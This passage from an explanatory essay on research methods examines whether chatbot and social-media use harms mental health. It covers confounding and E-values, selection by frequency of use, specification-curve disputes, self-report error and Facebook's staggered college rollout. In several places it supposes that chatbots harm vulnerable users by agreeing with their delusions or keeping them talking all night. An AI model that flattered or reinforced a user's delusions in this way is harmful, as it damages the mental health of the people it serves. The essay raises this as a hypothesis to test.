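Perlis and colleagues also asked whether participants used AI for work, for school or for personal reasons. Only personal use was significantly associated with depressive symptoms. This would make sense if intimate conversations did harm, but also if unhappy people were more likely to start them. The lack of an association with work use is not entirely reassuring, because people who use AI at work have jobs, and people with jobs tend to be less depressed. The researchers adjusted for income and education but not for employment, so the benefits of having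 a job could have hidden a small harm from using AI at work.

### No record of earlier illness

The researchers tested whether the association varied by gender or age, but not by any other characteristic. They found no difference by gender. The association was strongest among people aged 45 to 64, where daily users had 1.54 times the odds of at least moderate depression, followed by people aged 25 to 44, where they had 1.32 times the odds. These figures do not support the abstract's statement that the association held "particularly among younger users". The association was not statistically significant among adults under 25 or over 64, but those groups included only 214 and 155 daily users, too few to rule one out.

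The survey did not ask about previous psychiatric diagnoses, so it cannot show whether AI use affects people who were already ill more than others. Even if AI caused the whole gap of six percentage points between daily users and everyone else, daily use might have added six points to every daily user's risk. If a quarter of daily users were already mentally ill, the same gap would also appear if daily use added 24 points to their risk and nothing to the other daily users' risk.

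Splitting the participants by their PHQ-9 scores would not solve this. A participant who scored 15 in May might have been depressed for ten years or for three weeks, and AI use may itself have changed the score. Researchers would need a record of each person's health from before they started using AI.

### How strong would a confounder have to be?

Perlis and colleagues acknowledge that earlier diagnoses could have confounded their results. People with a history of depression might use AI more and also be more likely to have symptoms now. *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research* (VanderWeele and Ding, 2017) introduced a way to calculate how strong such an unmeasured confounder would have to be to explain away a result.

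A confounder has two relevant strengths. One is how many times more common it is among exposed people than among unexposed people (a). The other is how many times it multiplies the risk of the outcome (b). VanderWeele and Ding give the largest factor by which it could inflate a risk ratio:

largest inflation = (a × b) ÷ (a + b − 1)

The E-value is the smallest value that would be enough if a and b were equal, over and above whatever the researchers have already adjusted for. For a risk ratio RR greater than 1, the formula is:

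E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Perlis and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.29, but an odds ratio exaggerates the risk ratio when the outcome is common. VanderWeele and Ding suggest approximating the risk ratio by the square root of the odds ratio when the outcome affects more than about 15% of people. The square root of 1.29 is about 1.14, so the E-value is 1.14 + √(1.14 × 0.14), or about 1.5. A confounder that was 1.5 times as common among daily users and multiplied the risk of depression by 1.5 could explain the whole association. The E-value for the lower end of the confidence interval is about 1.35.

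The square root is only a rule of thumb. Applying the odds ratio directly to the 25.9% risk among less frequent users gives a risk ratio of 1.20 and an E-value of 1.7, which is still low. By comparison, VanderWeele and Ding discuss a study in which babies fed only formula were 3.9 times as likely to die of respiratory infections as those fed only breast milk. The E-value for that result is 7.2, and few confounders are that strong.

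Whether 1.5 is low also depends on the outcome. VanderWeele, Ding and Mathur (2019), in *Technical Considerations in the Use of the E-Value*, explain that an E-value of 2 is more reassuring for deaths from all causes than for suicide, because some known risk factors multiply the risk of suicide by five or ten. Depression also has strong risk factors, such as a previous episode. In *PHQ-8 Days*, an analysis of a large US survey from 2006, people who were not currently depressed but had once been diagnosed with depression averaged 15.6 symptom-days over two weeks, counting each symptom separately. People never diagnosed with depression or anxiety averaged 7.6.

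It is less clear how much more common earlier depression is among daily AI users. *Help-Seeking in the Age of AI* (Ueda, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 1,805 US adults under 50, provides a rough guide. Of those who used AI for their mental health at least once a week, 27% were seeing a mental health professional, compared with 19% of the others, a ratio of 1.4. A confounder that much more common among daily users would need to multiply the risk of depression by only about 1.7 to explain away the result of Perlis and colleagues. The ratio may be lower for general AI use, which should attract fewer patients. At a ratio of 1.2, the confounder would have to multiply the risk by between three and four, which is still believable for earlier depression.

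These calculations assume the worst case, and a real confounder of the same strength usually introduces less bias. But realistic numbers can also produce the result. Suppose AI has no effect, and 37% of daily users and 25% of other people have been depressed before. Suppose also that 60% of people with earlier depression now score 10 or more, compared with 16% of the rest. Then 32.3% of daily users and 27.0% of the others would score 10 or more, and the odds ratio would be 1.29.

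Loneliness and lost sleep could account for part of the association, so prior depression would not have to explain all of it. VanderWeele and colleagues point out that a group of confounders can be much stronger than any one of them.

A low E-value means only that this association is weak evidence of harm, not that AI is harmless. VanderWeele and Ding warn against treating weak evidence for an effect as evidence of no effect. The E-value does not account for measurement error or bias in who takes part in a survey, but it does cover some of what people usually call reverse causation. For example, if someone becomes depressed in March, uses AI more in April because of it, and is still depressed when surveyed in May, the depression in March is a confounder that researchers could have measured.

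### Trying a chatbot and using it all day

Buck and Maheux's survey, which found heavier chatbot use among people at risk of psychosis, gives a clearer picture of selection. In July 2025 they recruited Americans aged 18 to 25 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and analysed 952 responses. Participants completed a 21-item questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they found them. Buck and Maheux classed the 28% who scored 20 or more as being at elevated risk. The questionnaire is a screening tool and can't diagnose psychosis, and most of these people will probably never have a psychotic episode.

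People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried a chatbot or other generative AI. About 90% of them had, compared with 88% of those at low risk. The difference was in how often they used chatbots:

| Among people who had used generative AI | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use chatbots several times a day | 9.9% | 22.0% | 2.56 |
| Start six or more conversations on a day of use | 9.5% | 18.0% | 2.10 |
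| Used a chatbot on the day of the survey | 30.5% | 42.7% | 1.70 |
| Typically spend more than 30 minutes per session | 10.4% | 13.3% | 1.32 (not significant) |

The abstract lists use of more than 30 minutes among the significant differences, but the detailed results do not support this. People at elevated risk seem to use chatbots more often, but not clearly for longer each time. These odds ratios are unadjusted, so differences in employment or income, for example, could explain some of the gap.

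This sample shows almost no sign of selection when people who had used a chatbot are compared with those who had not, but a lot when frequent users are compared with occasional ones. Of those who used chatbots several times a day, 47% were at elevated risk, compared with 26% of less frequent users. That ratio, 1.8, is above the 1.5 needed in the E-value calculation for depression. If the symptoms came before the heavy use and also raise the risk of depression by at least half, selection this strong could produce an association like the one Perlis and colleagues found.

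Ueda and colleagues found the same pattern for suicidal thoughts. Adults who had suicidal thoughts in the past year were about as likely as others to use AI for their mental health at least once a week (adjusted odds ratio 1.03). But they had 2.42 times the odds of using it heavily, for instance every day, or for at least half an hour on five or six days a week. The second figure is imprecise because there were only 99 heavy users.

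As chatbots became common, selection may have shifted from whether people use them to how much they use them. When few people used chatbots, having tried one distinguished a person from most others. It distinguishes young adults much less once nine in ten of them have tried one. In the survey by Perlis and colleagues, whose participants were older and more varied, more than half had never used AI, so the choice to try it might still be selective.

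Researchers could avoid some of this selection by comparing people who have used a chatbot with people who never have, but harm would then be harder to detect. In the invented table of two scales, heavy use raised patients' risk of deterioration by four percentage points. If heavy users made up 13% of the patients who used chatbots, like the several-times-a-day users in Buck and Maheux's sample, and lighter use had no effect, average risk among all users would rise by only about half a percentage point. Comparing heavy users with light users would keep the full four-point difference but bring back the selection.

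### What people use it for

People at higher risk of psychosis also used AI for different reasons. In Buck and Maheux's sample, risk scores correlated most strongly with using AI for emotional support (r = 0.33, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one) and only weakly with using it for learning (0.14) or to automate tasks (0.15). Among people at elevated risk, 46.5% regarded an AI system as a therapist, compared with 22.0% of those at low risk. The elevated-risk group was also more likely to regard one as a friend or romantic partner.

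*One-third of users employ AI for mental health support* (Gawel, 2026) reports that nearly a third of adults who used generative AI had turned to it for help with their mental health. The share was almost half among those with severe psychological distress.

Selection by purpose can occur even when people aren't talking to chatbots about their feelings. The University of Florida's announcement *Turning to AI for health answers may signal anxiety, depression* (2026) describes a study of nearly 100,000 young adults, using data from 2023 and 2024. About 47% of those who asked AI about their health screened positive for depression, compared with 38% of those who did not. The researchers adjusted for age, sex, race and socioeconomic status, among other factors. The announcement does not mention adjusting for physical health, although a painful illness gives people more to ask about and can also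 make them depressed. Yusen Zhai, who led the study, suggests that asking AI about health could affect depression, or the reverse.

Adjusting for purpose could remove some of this selection, but also part of the effect. If chatbots harm people mainly by agreeing with them during emotional conversations, comparing only people with the same purpose may remove much of the difference in exposure. A better design defines the exposure by purpose from the start, for example as using a chatbot for emotional support, and compares those users with people who were equally distressed beforehand but did not use one that way.

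In *Beyond Frequency*, Cao, Zhai and Zheng (2026) surveyed 3,283 university students, mostly in the Chinese region of Guangxi, and found no association between how often they used AI and their depressive symptoms. The question about frequency covered only study and work, so this result does not contradict the American results on personal use. Most students also answered near the top of the five-point frequency scale, which left few light users for comparison.

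Of the eight purposes the researchers examined separately, using AI to search for information, translate or generate creative material was associated with slightly fewer depressive symptoms, while using it for writing assistance, programming or companionship was associated with slightly more. Translating documents is unlikely to protect students from depression, and debugging code is unlikely to cause it, so these associations probably reflect differences between the students, such as what they study and whether they are struggling with their coursework. The association with companionship may have a similar explanation. It was no larger than the others and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers accounted for students' AI skills and their anxiety when AI was unavailable.

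An earlier survey of 1,004 Chinese students did link chatbot use with depression, according to the review *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*. Only 45.8% of those students used chatbots, so the survey compared users with non-users rather than frequent users with slightly less frequent ones.

### Delusions in the conversation

Buck and Maheux also asked about 16 experiences with AI that resemble delusions or might reinforce them. All 16 were more common in the elevated-risk group, where 13% to 31% of people agreed with each item. For example, 25.3% of those at elevated risk agreed that "AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions", compared with 6.1% of those at low risk. For "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me", the figures were 17.0% and 3.1%.

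These answers suggest that many vulnerable young people bring suspicious or grandiose ideas to chatbots, or form such ideas about them, but they do not show that the chatbots made the ideas stronger. Someone who already believes that a neighbour is spying on them will probably mention it to a chatbot, just as they might to a friend or on a forum. The survey had no question about when the belief began. "AI has shown me" is the participant's own account of cause and effect, and a person with paranoid beliefs may find confirmation in a neutral reply.

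The two questionnaires also overlap. One measures psychosis risk, partly through suspicious thoughts, and the other measures suspicious thoughts involving AI. A generally suspicious person will tend to score highly on both even if AI has had no influence, and Buck and Maheux acknowledge that some of their measures may overlap in this way. People with ordinary political opinions could also agree with some items. For instance, 14.7% of the low-risk group agreed that AI is basically a way for the powerful to try to control the world.

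Buck and Maheux say their data show neither harm nor benefit. A participant could have agreed with the same items whether the chatbot encouraged the beliefs, gently questioned them or advised the person to see a doctor. To find out whether chatbots strengthened or weakened the beliefs, researchers would need to know how firmly people held a belief before they first mentioned it to a chatbot, what the chatbot replied, and how firmly they held it afterwards.

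## The dispute over social media and teenage wellbeing

Psychologists have argued for almost a decade about whether social media makes teenagers unhappy. Much of their evidence resembles the chatbot surveys, because teenagers reported their use and their mood at the same time. The samples are far larger, with hundreds of thousands of teenagers, yet researchers analysing the same data have reached opposite conclusions.

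### Trends and correlations

Jean Twenge, a psychologist at San Diego State University, and Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University, argue that social media is a major cause of teenage mental illness. They point first to depression among American teenagers, which began rising in the early 2010s and had doubled by 2019, according to written testimony to the US Senate Commerce Committee. Emergency admissions for self-harm rose too, which suggests that teenagers had not merely become more willing to report symptoms. Haidt's *Why Some Researchers Think I'm Wrong About Social Media and Mental Illness* dates the start to around 2012 in five English-speaking countries, about when smartphones were becoming common.

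Much else changed in those years, and a national trend cannot show whether the teenagers who became depressed were the ones using social media. Twenge therefore also compared individuals, using surveys of 506,820 to 1.1 million adolescents. *Does putting down your smartphone make you happier?* reports correlations between happiness and screen activities ranging from −0.01 for reading news online to −0.11 for using the internet. Teenagers who spent a little time on screens were the happiest. In *Increases in Depression, Self-Harm, and Suicide Among U.S. Adolescents After 2012*, Twenge takes this as a sign that heavy use is the problem, perhaps because it leaves less time for seeing friends in person.

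Candice Odgers, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks the influence mostly runs the other way. In *The great rewiring* (2024), a review of Haidt's book *The Anxious Generation*, she writes that when studies do find associations over time, they suggest that young people with existing mental health problems use social media more, or differently. The influence could also run both ways. Orben, Dienlin and Przybylski (2019) found small associations in both directions in *Social media's enduring effect on adolescent life satisfaction*.

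Haidt has another reason to distrust weak correlations. He argues in his newsletter, After Babel, that social media changed life for a whole generation, including those who stayed off it. If all of a girl's friends have moved to Instagram, she may be lonely whether or not she joins them. Comparing girls who use Instagram with girls who don't would then understate the harm, because both groups would be worse off than in a world without it. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to test with surveys, since a weak correlation would fit it about as well as a strong one.

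### Running every defensible analysis

Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski, both then at the University of Oxford, thought much of the disagreement came from the many choices involved in analysing a large survey. In *Improving Transparency*, a thesis chapter based on their 2019 study, Orben explains how they addressed this with specification-curve analysis. A specification is one complete set of choices about how to analyse the data. Researchers run every specification they could defend, instead of picking one, and look at the spread of results.

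The first step is to list the choices. The Youth Risk Behavior Survey, for example, asks American teenagers five questions about sadness and suicidal behaviour, and researchers can measure wellbeing with any of 31 combinations of them. They can define technology use as watching television, as using electronic devices or as the mean of the two. They can average the answers on wellbeing, or count everyone who said yes to at least one question. They can include or omit control variables, such as ethnicity. That makes 31 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 372 specifications.

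The second step is to run every specification and rank the results. Orben and Przybylski did this for three surveys covering 355,358 teenagers. The British survey has so many wellbeing questions that they ran only a sample of its specifications, mostly chosen at random.

| Survey | Country | Defensible specifications | Median association (β) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth Risk Behavior Survey | US | 372 | −0.035 |
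| Monitoring the Future | US | 40,966 | −0.005 |
| Millennium Cohort Study | UK | 603,979,752 (20,004 run) | −0.032 |

A β of −0.035 means that when technology use is one standard deviation higher, wellbeing is 0.035 standard deviations lower. Technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in wellbeing.

Next, they tested whether chance could have produced these medians. They altered the data to remove any association, drew 500 random samples and repeated the whole analysis on each. None of the 500 medians was as large as the real one, so a small association almost certainly exists, though the test cannot show what causes it.

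As a fourth step, Orben and Przybylski compared technology with other things in the same surveys. In the first American survey, being bullied had an association with wellbeing 4.3 times as large as technology's, and eating potatoes had one 0.9 times as large. In the British survey, wearing glasses had a more negative association than technology did. The Oxford Internet Institute mentioned the potato comparison in the opening paragraph of its announcement, and newspapers picked up the story.

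The choice of comparison affects how worrying the association between technology use and wellbeing seems. In the British data, it was also about the same size as the associations for binge drinking and being arrested, which few parents would find reassuring. A standardised coefficient depends partly on how common an exposure is. Few 14-year-olds have been arrested, so arrests explain little of the variation in wellbeing among all 14-year-olds, however badly they affect those few.

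The curves did show that researchers' choices affect the results. Orben compared Twenge's analyses of Monitoring the Future with the alternatives. For social media, Twenge's result was at the 12th percentile, meaning that most other defensible choices would have produced a less negative one.

### What the median left out

Twenge and Haidt replied that Orben and Przybylski had also made choices, and that these had shrunk the association. *Underestimating digital media harm* (2020) responds to the 2019 study. In *Screens, Teens, and Psychological Well-Being* (2020), Twenge, Blake and colleagues give a more detailed list of objections to a second Orben and Przybylski study, which used time diaries. They object to combining social media with television and phone calls, to analysing boys and girls together, and to assuming that wellbeing changes in a straight line as use increases.

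In 2022, critics re-ran the specification curves on the same three surveys. They separated social media from other screen time and girls from boys, and dropped controls that social media might affect. Among girls, the median associations between social media and mental health ranged from −0.11 to −0.24, at least three times as large as any original median. *Social media behaviors and symptoms of anxiety and depression* notes that not every study finds a stronger association in girls.

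The dispute over controls is the hardest to settle. In the British survey, the median association was −0.068 without controls and −0.005 with them, so adding controls removed nearly all of it. One of the controls was parents' psychological distress. If distressed parents have unhappy children who turn to their phones, distress is a confounder, and researchers should adjust for it. But if a child's heavy use distresses the parents, and this makes the child unhappy, distress is part of how the use does harm, and adjusting for it hides some of that harm. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities with a survey taken at one time. Twenge and Haidt's side warns against adjusting for too much, while Sewall and Parry (2024) used simulations to show how ignoring confounders can bias the conclusions.

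In *Specification Analysis for Technology Use and Teenager Well-Being*, the statisticians Semken and Rossell (2022) take neither side. They object to using the median of all the analyses, because it gives equal weight to good and bad ones and combines answers to different questions. In the American survey, teenagers who used electronic devices for five or more hours a day had 1.88 times the odds of having thought about suicide, compared with those who used none. Heavy television viewers had no higher odds than light viewers. In the British survey, heavy users of social media had 2.72 times the odds of reporting depressive symptoms, but their parents reported fewer difficulties than the parents of non-users did. Averaging these opposite results gives a figure near zero. Semken and Rossell do not claim that social media caused the symptoms, and they note that sadness could lead to more use.

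The two sides also describe results of the same size in different ways. Twenge and colleagues report that in an Irish survey, 12.0% of heavy screen users had problems with adjustment, nearly double the 6.4% of light users. But if the two groups were equally large, the correlation would be only about 0.10, and screen use would explain about 1% of the variation. A reader shown only one of these figures would probably be alarmed by the near doubling but not by the 1%.

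### A badly affected minority?

A small average correlation can hide a large effect in a few people. If the correlation between social media use and wellbeing is −0.05 overall, it could be −0.05 in every group of teenagers, or it could be −0.5 in one tenth of them and zero in the rest, if the two groups are otherwise alike. In the second case, use would explain 25% of the variation in wellbeing within the vulnerable tenth, but only 0.25% among all teenagers.

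The same correlation of −0.05 could arise if social media harmed nobody and unhappy teenagers used it slightly more, so a small correlation is not evidence that a vulnerable minority exists. To find one, researchers need a hypothesis about who might be in it. *Affective reactivity to upward social comparisons rather than social media use* tested one such hypothesis and found that depressive symptoms increased more in young teenagers whose mood reacted strongly when they compared themselves with people who seemed better off. The amount of social media use did not predict an increase.

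### Remembered and logged screen time

Most of these surveys relied on teenagers' own estimates of their screen time, and people are bad at estimating it. *Stress and Mood Associations With Smartphone Use in University Students* cites a meta-analysis in which fewer than 10% of estimates came within 5% of the time the device had logged. In *Systematic Bias in Self-Reported Social Media Use*, 319 students reported an average of 146 minutes of social media a day, but the logged average was 102. Women overestimated by 58 minutes and men by 22.

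Errors in self-reported social media use that are unrelated to mood usually make the association between use and wellbeing look weaker. If estimates correlate at 0.5 with true use, a true correlation of −0.10 between use and wellbeing will appear as −0.05. Errors that depend on mood are more troublesome because they can create an association where none exists. Suppose depressed and healthy teenagers all spend an average of two hours a day on social media, but the depressed ones feel guilty about it and report two and a half. The survey data will then show a false difference of 30 minutes. Recruiting more teenagers will make the estimate of that difference more precise but will not remove the error.

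Some evidence suggests that errors in estimated use vary with mood. *Problematic Smartphone Usage in Singaporean University Students* cites earlier work that linked less accurate estimates to more depression and loneliness. *Examining measurement discrepancies in adolescent screen media activity* compared estimates with phone logs for 495 American adolescents. Their estimates of use over the past year were associated with internalising symptoms, such as anxiety and low mood, but the logged times were not. However, the association with estimated use was tiny (β = 0.05), and both measures were associated with externalising symptoms, such as aggression.

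Twenge and colleagues defend self-reports. They say that Orben and Przybylski found poor agreement between estimates and time diaries partly because the estimates and diaries covered different activities. The correlation between them was 0.33 for gaming alone, compared with 0.18 for all the measures combined. Heavy social media users were also more likely to be depressed, whether their use was measured by estimates or diaries. But teenagers fill in time diaries themselves, so mood might distort both measures.

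### One teenager at a time

Patti Valkenburg and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam have tried to estimate the effect of social media on each teenager separately by asking the same people about their use and mood many times. Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues (2020), in *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent*, questioned Dutch teenagers six times a day for a week. After passive use, such as scrolling through posts, 46% of them tended to feel better, 10% worse and 44% no different.

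Five years later, the group published a much more negative result in *Diverse platforms, diverse effects* (van der Wal, Beyens and colleagues, 2025). They sent 479 teenagers a questionnaire every evening for 100 days in 2023 and asked them to look up their screen time on their phones. Social media seemed to reduce the wellbeing of 64.3% of them, increase that of 11.3%, and have little or no effect on the other 24.4%. On average, teenagers were less happy on days when they used TikTok, YouTube or Instagram more, and slightly happier on days when they used Snapchat more. WhatsApp made no difference to their happiness, though they felt closer to their friends when they used it.

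"Reduced wellbeing" covers some very small changes. The researchers counted a teenager as negatively affected if the standardised effect was below −0.05. At that threshold, a typical participant was three-quarters of a point less happy, on a scale from 0 to 100, on days when they used social media for about an hour and a half more than usual. The average effect was a little over one point.

It is also unclear whether social media use affected happiness or happiness affected use, because the teenagers reported both on the same evening. The researchers adjusted for each teenager's happiness the day before, but not for what had happened since. For example, a teenager who quarrels with a friend at school may come home unhappy and spend the evening on TikTok.

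Chance is a further problem, because with about 92 evenings per person, an individual estimate can easily be wrong by 0.1, twice the cut-off. If social media had exactly the same effect, −0.08, on every teenager, and researchers estimated it separately for each person, chance alone would put roughly 61% in the "harmed" group, 28% in the "unaffected" group and 11% in the "helped" group. These figures are close to the published ones. The comparison is a little unfair to van der Wal and colleagues, since their statistical model removes much of the noise by pulling uncertain individual estimates towards the average. Some of the differences between teenagers are probably real, but the individual estimates are too uncertain to tell a particular teenager that they are in the "helped" group.

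In *Changing or stable?* (Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues, 2024), the group tested whether the individual effects last by studying 297 teenagers for three weeks in late 2019 and another three in June 2020. Teenagers who were happier than their peers the first time tended to be happier the second time (r = 0.73), but the estimated effects of social media on their happiness hardly persisted (r = 0.11). Only 3% seemed to be harmed both times and 6% helped both times, while about half changed category. The Dutch lockdown came between the two periods and may have changed what social media meant to them. The individual estimates may also have been too noisy to repeat.

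In *How should we investigate variation in the relation between social media and well-being?*, Johannes, Masur and colleagues (2024) argue that sorting a sample's estimates into groups tells researchers too little about teenagers in general. They recommend first testing whether the effect really varies, then looking for characteristics that explain the variation. Vuorre and colleagues (2025) add that the associations found so far provide little evidence about causation.

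### How much evidence before acting?

The two camps also disagree about the burden of proof. Odgers writes that claims as serious as Haidt's "require serious evidence", and Przybylski, quoted by Fortune, says "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence". Haidt thinks waiting for proof is the riskier choice, because many more children will become ill if the sceptics are wrong, while children will have spent a few years with less social media if he is. Odgers replies that a false alarm could also do harm by distracting from the real causes of the crisis.

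They disagree less about what to do than the tone suggests. Odgers supports stricter content moderation and wants companies to consider users' ages in designing their platforms. She objects mainly to age limits and phone bans, which she expects to be ineffective or even backfire. A weak case may be enough for a measure with few downsides, such as Østergaard's advice to patients, but a ban needs a stronger case because it also takes something away from teenagers who benefit.

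Recent reviews have not ended the dispute. A 2026 meta-analysis by Sam Teague and colleagues combined 153 studies that followed about 360,000 children and teenagers over time. *Massive analysis of longitudinal data links social media to poorer youth mental health* (Dolan, 2026) reports that those who used social media more went on to have more depression, anxiety and thoughts of self-harm, among other problems. The associations were small to moderate. This is better evidence than a single survey because the researchers measured social media use before the outcomes. But Teague acknowledges that children who were already struggling may have used social media differently, and that many of the studies did not properly account for baseline health. She still wants governments and companies to act because the pattern is so consistent, although consistency is less persuasive if most of the studies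 share the same flaw.

Mansfield and colleagues (2025) are more critical of how governments have used the research. In their review, they say policymakers have relied on "inconsistent, non-causal or ungeneralisable evidence", and they want researchers to study new technologies with more care and coordination. Australia has already banned social media for children.

Courts are already hearing cases about social media and teenage wellbeing, though researchers still disagree. In a recent American trial brought by a young woman known as KGM, social media companies argued that there was no scientific evidence that their platforms harm teenagers' mental health. After Babel's *The Case Against Social Media* offers seven lines of evidence in reply and says that thousands of similar cases are coming. A civil jury has to decide what probably happened to one person, and averages are least useful for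 that. Several of the seven lines go beyond correlations, and the most important are experiments in which people give up social media.

### Mistakes that chatbot research could repeat

Orben and Przybylski combined television with social media, and chatbot researchers could similarly combine translation and programming with all-night conversations about a dead brother. Perlis and colleagues found a significant association with depression only for personal use, so a study that averaged over all purposes might find almost no association and miss patients like Ms. A.

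Sleep could pose the same problem as parents' distress. Ms. A's lost sleep was a possible confounder, but some of it resulted from talking to ChatGPT all night. If chatbots harm patients partly by reducing their sleep, adjusting for sleep measured in the same week as the chatbot use would hide some of the harm. Researchers should instead adjust for sleep measured before the chatbot use begins.

Most survey findings about heavy chatbot use rely on people's own estimates. In Buck and Maheux's survey, people at elevated risk of psychosis reported using chatbots more often than others did. They may really have used them more, or people who worry about AI may remember their use differently. Chatbot companies already have chat logs that could settle this.

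Recorded cases at Vanderbilt rose after the release of GPT-4o, just as teenage depression rose after 2012, but other things were changing at the same time in both periods, so the timing alone is weak evidence of the cause.

Researchers could also dismiss a real harm because it explains little of the variation in outcomes. In the invented table of two scales, heavy use led to 40 extra deteriorations among every 1,000 patients. But in a study with equal numbers of heavy users and other patients, heavy use would explain only about 0.2% of the variation in who deteriorated, half the figure that Orben and Przybylski considered too small to matter in practice.

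## Facebook's arrival at colleges and experiments in quitting it

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and opened to other American colleges, a few at a time, over the next two and a half years. Only people with an email address from a participating college could join. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses this gradual rollout as a natural experiment, an event outside users' control that changes exposure for some people and not for others. Students' depression could not affect how early they got access, so the study avoids the main weakness of the surveys in the dispute over social media.

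### Comparing changes

The colleges that got Facebook first were more selective than the others, and their students already had worse mental health. Comparing colleges with and without Facebook would have mistaken this existing difference for an effect of Facebook. Braghieri and colleagues instead compared how students' mental health changed at each group of colleges, a method called difference-in-differences. In the invented figures below, the first college gets Facebook between the two surveys.

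| College | Depressed students, first survey | Depressed students, second survey | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gets Facebook | 28% | 33% | +5 points |
| Still without Facebook | 24% | 27% | +3 points |

In the second survey, depression is six points more common at the first college, but it was already four points more common there at the start. Between the surveys, it rose by five points at the first college and by three at the college without Facebook. The estimated effect of Facebook is the difference between those rises, two points.

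This is correct only if depression at the first college would also have risen by three points without Facebook. Statisticians call this the parallel trends assumption. The colleges can start at different levels, but without Facebook, depression would have to rise by the same amount at both. If growing academic pressure at selective colleges would have raised depression by five points anyway, Facebook had no effect.

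Nobody can observe what would have happened without Facebook, but researchers can check whether mental health was following similar trends at the colleges before it arrived. Braghieri and colleagues looked back as far as eight semesters and found no sign that the trends differed. Something else could still have changed at the same colleges at the same time, so they also compared students at the same college in the same survey. In early 2006, for example, a first-year student at Harvard had had access to Facebook for one full semester, and a final-year student for more than three. Longer access was still associated with worse mental health.

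### When the comparison college already has Facebook

Staggered dates can cause a subtler error. Suppose that Facebook raises depression by two points after one year and four points after two years, and that nothing else changes. College A gets Facebook a year before college B. During B's first year with Facebook, depression rises by two points at B and also at A, where it goes from two points above its old level to four. An analyst who uses A as the comparison for B will subtract one rise from the other and conclude that Facebook had no effect on depression at B.

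The standard regression for staggered dates averages many comparisons between pairs of groups, including some like this one, so it can underestimate an effect that grows. Braghieri and colleagues therefore repeated their analysis with four newer methods that use only colleges still without Facebook as comparisons. All four showed harm that increased over time, whereas the standard regression showed a fairly flat effect. But no comparison colleges remain once Facebook has reached all of them, so the newer methods could measure the effect over only two semesters.

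### One more depressed student in fifty

The researchers used published lists and archived copies of Facebook's front page to work out when it arrived at 775 colleges. They combined these dates with responses from 2000 to 2008 to the National College Health Assessment, a survey of students' health. Their main analysis covers 359,827 full-time undergraduates. The survey did not record who used Facebook, so the results describe the effect of having it on campus, including any effect on students who never joined. Few students never joined, since about 85% of those at colleges with access had a profile by September 2005.

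Facebook's arrival worsened an index of mental health problems by 0.085 standard deviations (95% confidence interval roughly 0.02 to 0.15), about 22% of the effect of losing a job. The survey did not include the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, so Braghieri and colleagues gave both questionnaires to more than 500 other students to work out how to convert results from one to the other. They estimate that Facebook raised the share of students with depression from 25% to 27%. Symptoms of depression and anxiety worsened most, while anorexia and bulimia hardly changed.

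After Facebook arrived, students left as many mental health questions blank as before, and they were no more likely to report drug use or sexual assault, which also carry a stigma. This suggests that they had not simply become more willing to admit to problems.

Braghieri and colleagues also calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019. But the calculation assumes that the harm does not build up with longer exposure, and their own results suggest that it does.

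### Students at higher predicted risk

For research on already-ill users, the most useful part of the study is its test of whether Facebook did more harm to vulnerable students. Dividing students by whether they had a diagnosis when surveyed could give a misleading answer, because Facebook may have caused some of the diagnoses. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 students are ill, with an average symptom score of 20, and the other 800 score 5. Facebook then makes 50 of the healthy students ill, raising their scores to 12, and affects nobody else. The average score among ill students falls from 20 to 18.4, so Facebook appears to have helped them even though its only effect was to harm 50 healthy students.

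A record of each student's health before Facebook arrived would solve this, but the survey questioned new samples of students instead of following the same ones. Braghieri and colleagues predicted each student's susceptibility in three steps:

1. They took only students surveyed before Facebook reached their college, and noted who had ever received a psychiatric diagnosis.
2. They looked for the combination of age, year in college, gender, race, US citizenship and height that best predicted a diagnosis. They used LASSO, a regression method that drops predictors that add little.
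3. They applied the resulting formula to all the students, including those surveyed after Facebook arrived, and divided them into five equal groups by predicted risk.

Facebook cannot change anyone's age or height, and it had no influence on the formula, so each student would be in the same group with or without Facebook on campus. The researchers could therefore test for effect modification by running a separate difference-in-differences comparison within each group and then comparing the effects.

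Symptoms tended to worsen more in the groups at higher predicted risk. An index of diagnosis and treatment for depression rose by 0.063 standard deviations in the top fifth, four times as much as in the bottom fifth, and the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Depression diagnoses, psychotherapy and antidepressant use all increased significantly in the top fifth.

The result for treatment is weaker evidence of special vulnerability than it looks. Suppose that symptoms follow a bell curve in two groups, and that 5% of one group and 20% of the other are ill enough to seek treatment. If Facebook worsens everyone's symptoms by 0.085 standard deviations, the share seeking treatment will rise by about 0.9 percentage points in the first group and 2.5 in the second, because the second group has more people close to the threshold. The pattern for symptoms is less open to this objection, so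 it matters more.

The high-risk students may also have used Facebook more. Depression is more common in women, so the formula probably put more women in the top groups, and surveys show that women use social media more often than men. Since the college survey did not measure use, nobody can tell whether the high-risk students were more sensitive to Facebook or just used it more.

A student in the top fifth is not necessarily ill, either. The six demographic traits predict mental illness only roughly, and they leave out most of what makes a particular student vulnerable, such as having a parent with bipolar disorder. Chatbot researchers could do better with medical records. A diagnosis made before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 cannot be a result of using ChatGPT, and it is a far better guide to who is ill than demographic traits are. For people too young to have been diagnosed by then,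 researchers would still need a prediction like the one Braghieri and colleagues made.

The method is easier to apply to chatbots than the finding is. Braghieri and colleagues think that Facebook did harm mainly by encouraging students to compare themselves with their peers. The effect was larger, for example, for students who lived off campus, who might have felt left out. Chatbots do not show users their peers' social lives, and if chatbots harm patients by agreeing with their delusions, a different group of people may be at risk.

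### Paying people to leave

Randomised experiments do not have to assume parallel trends, because chance decides who gives up the platform. MindBlog's *Effects of social media on well-being* (2020) describes one by the economist Hunt Allcott and others, who paid Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. Those who deactivated spent less time online, watched more television alone, saw more of their friends and family, and reported greater wellbeing.

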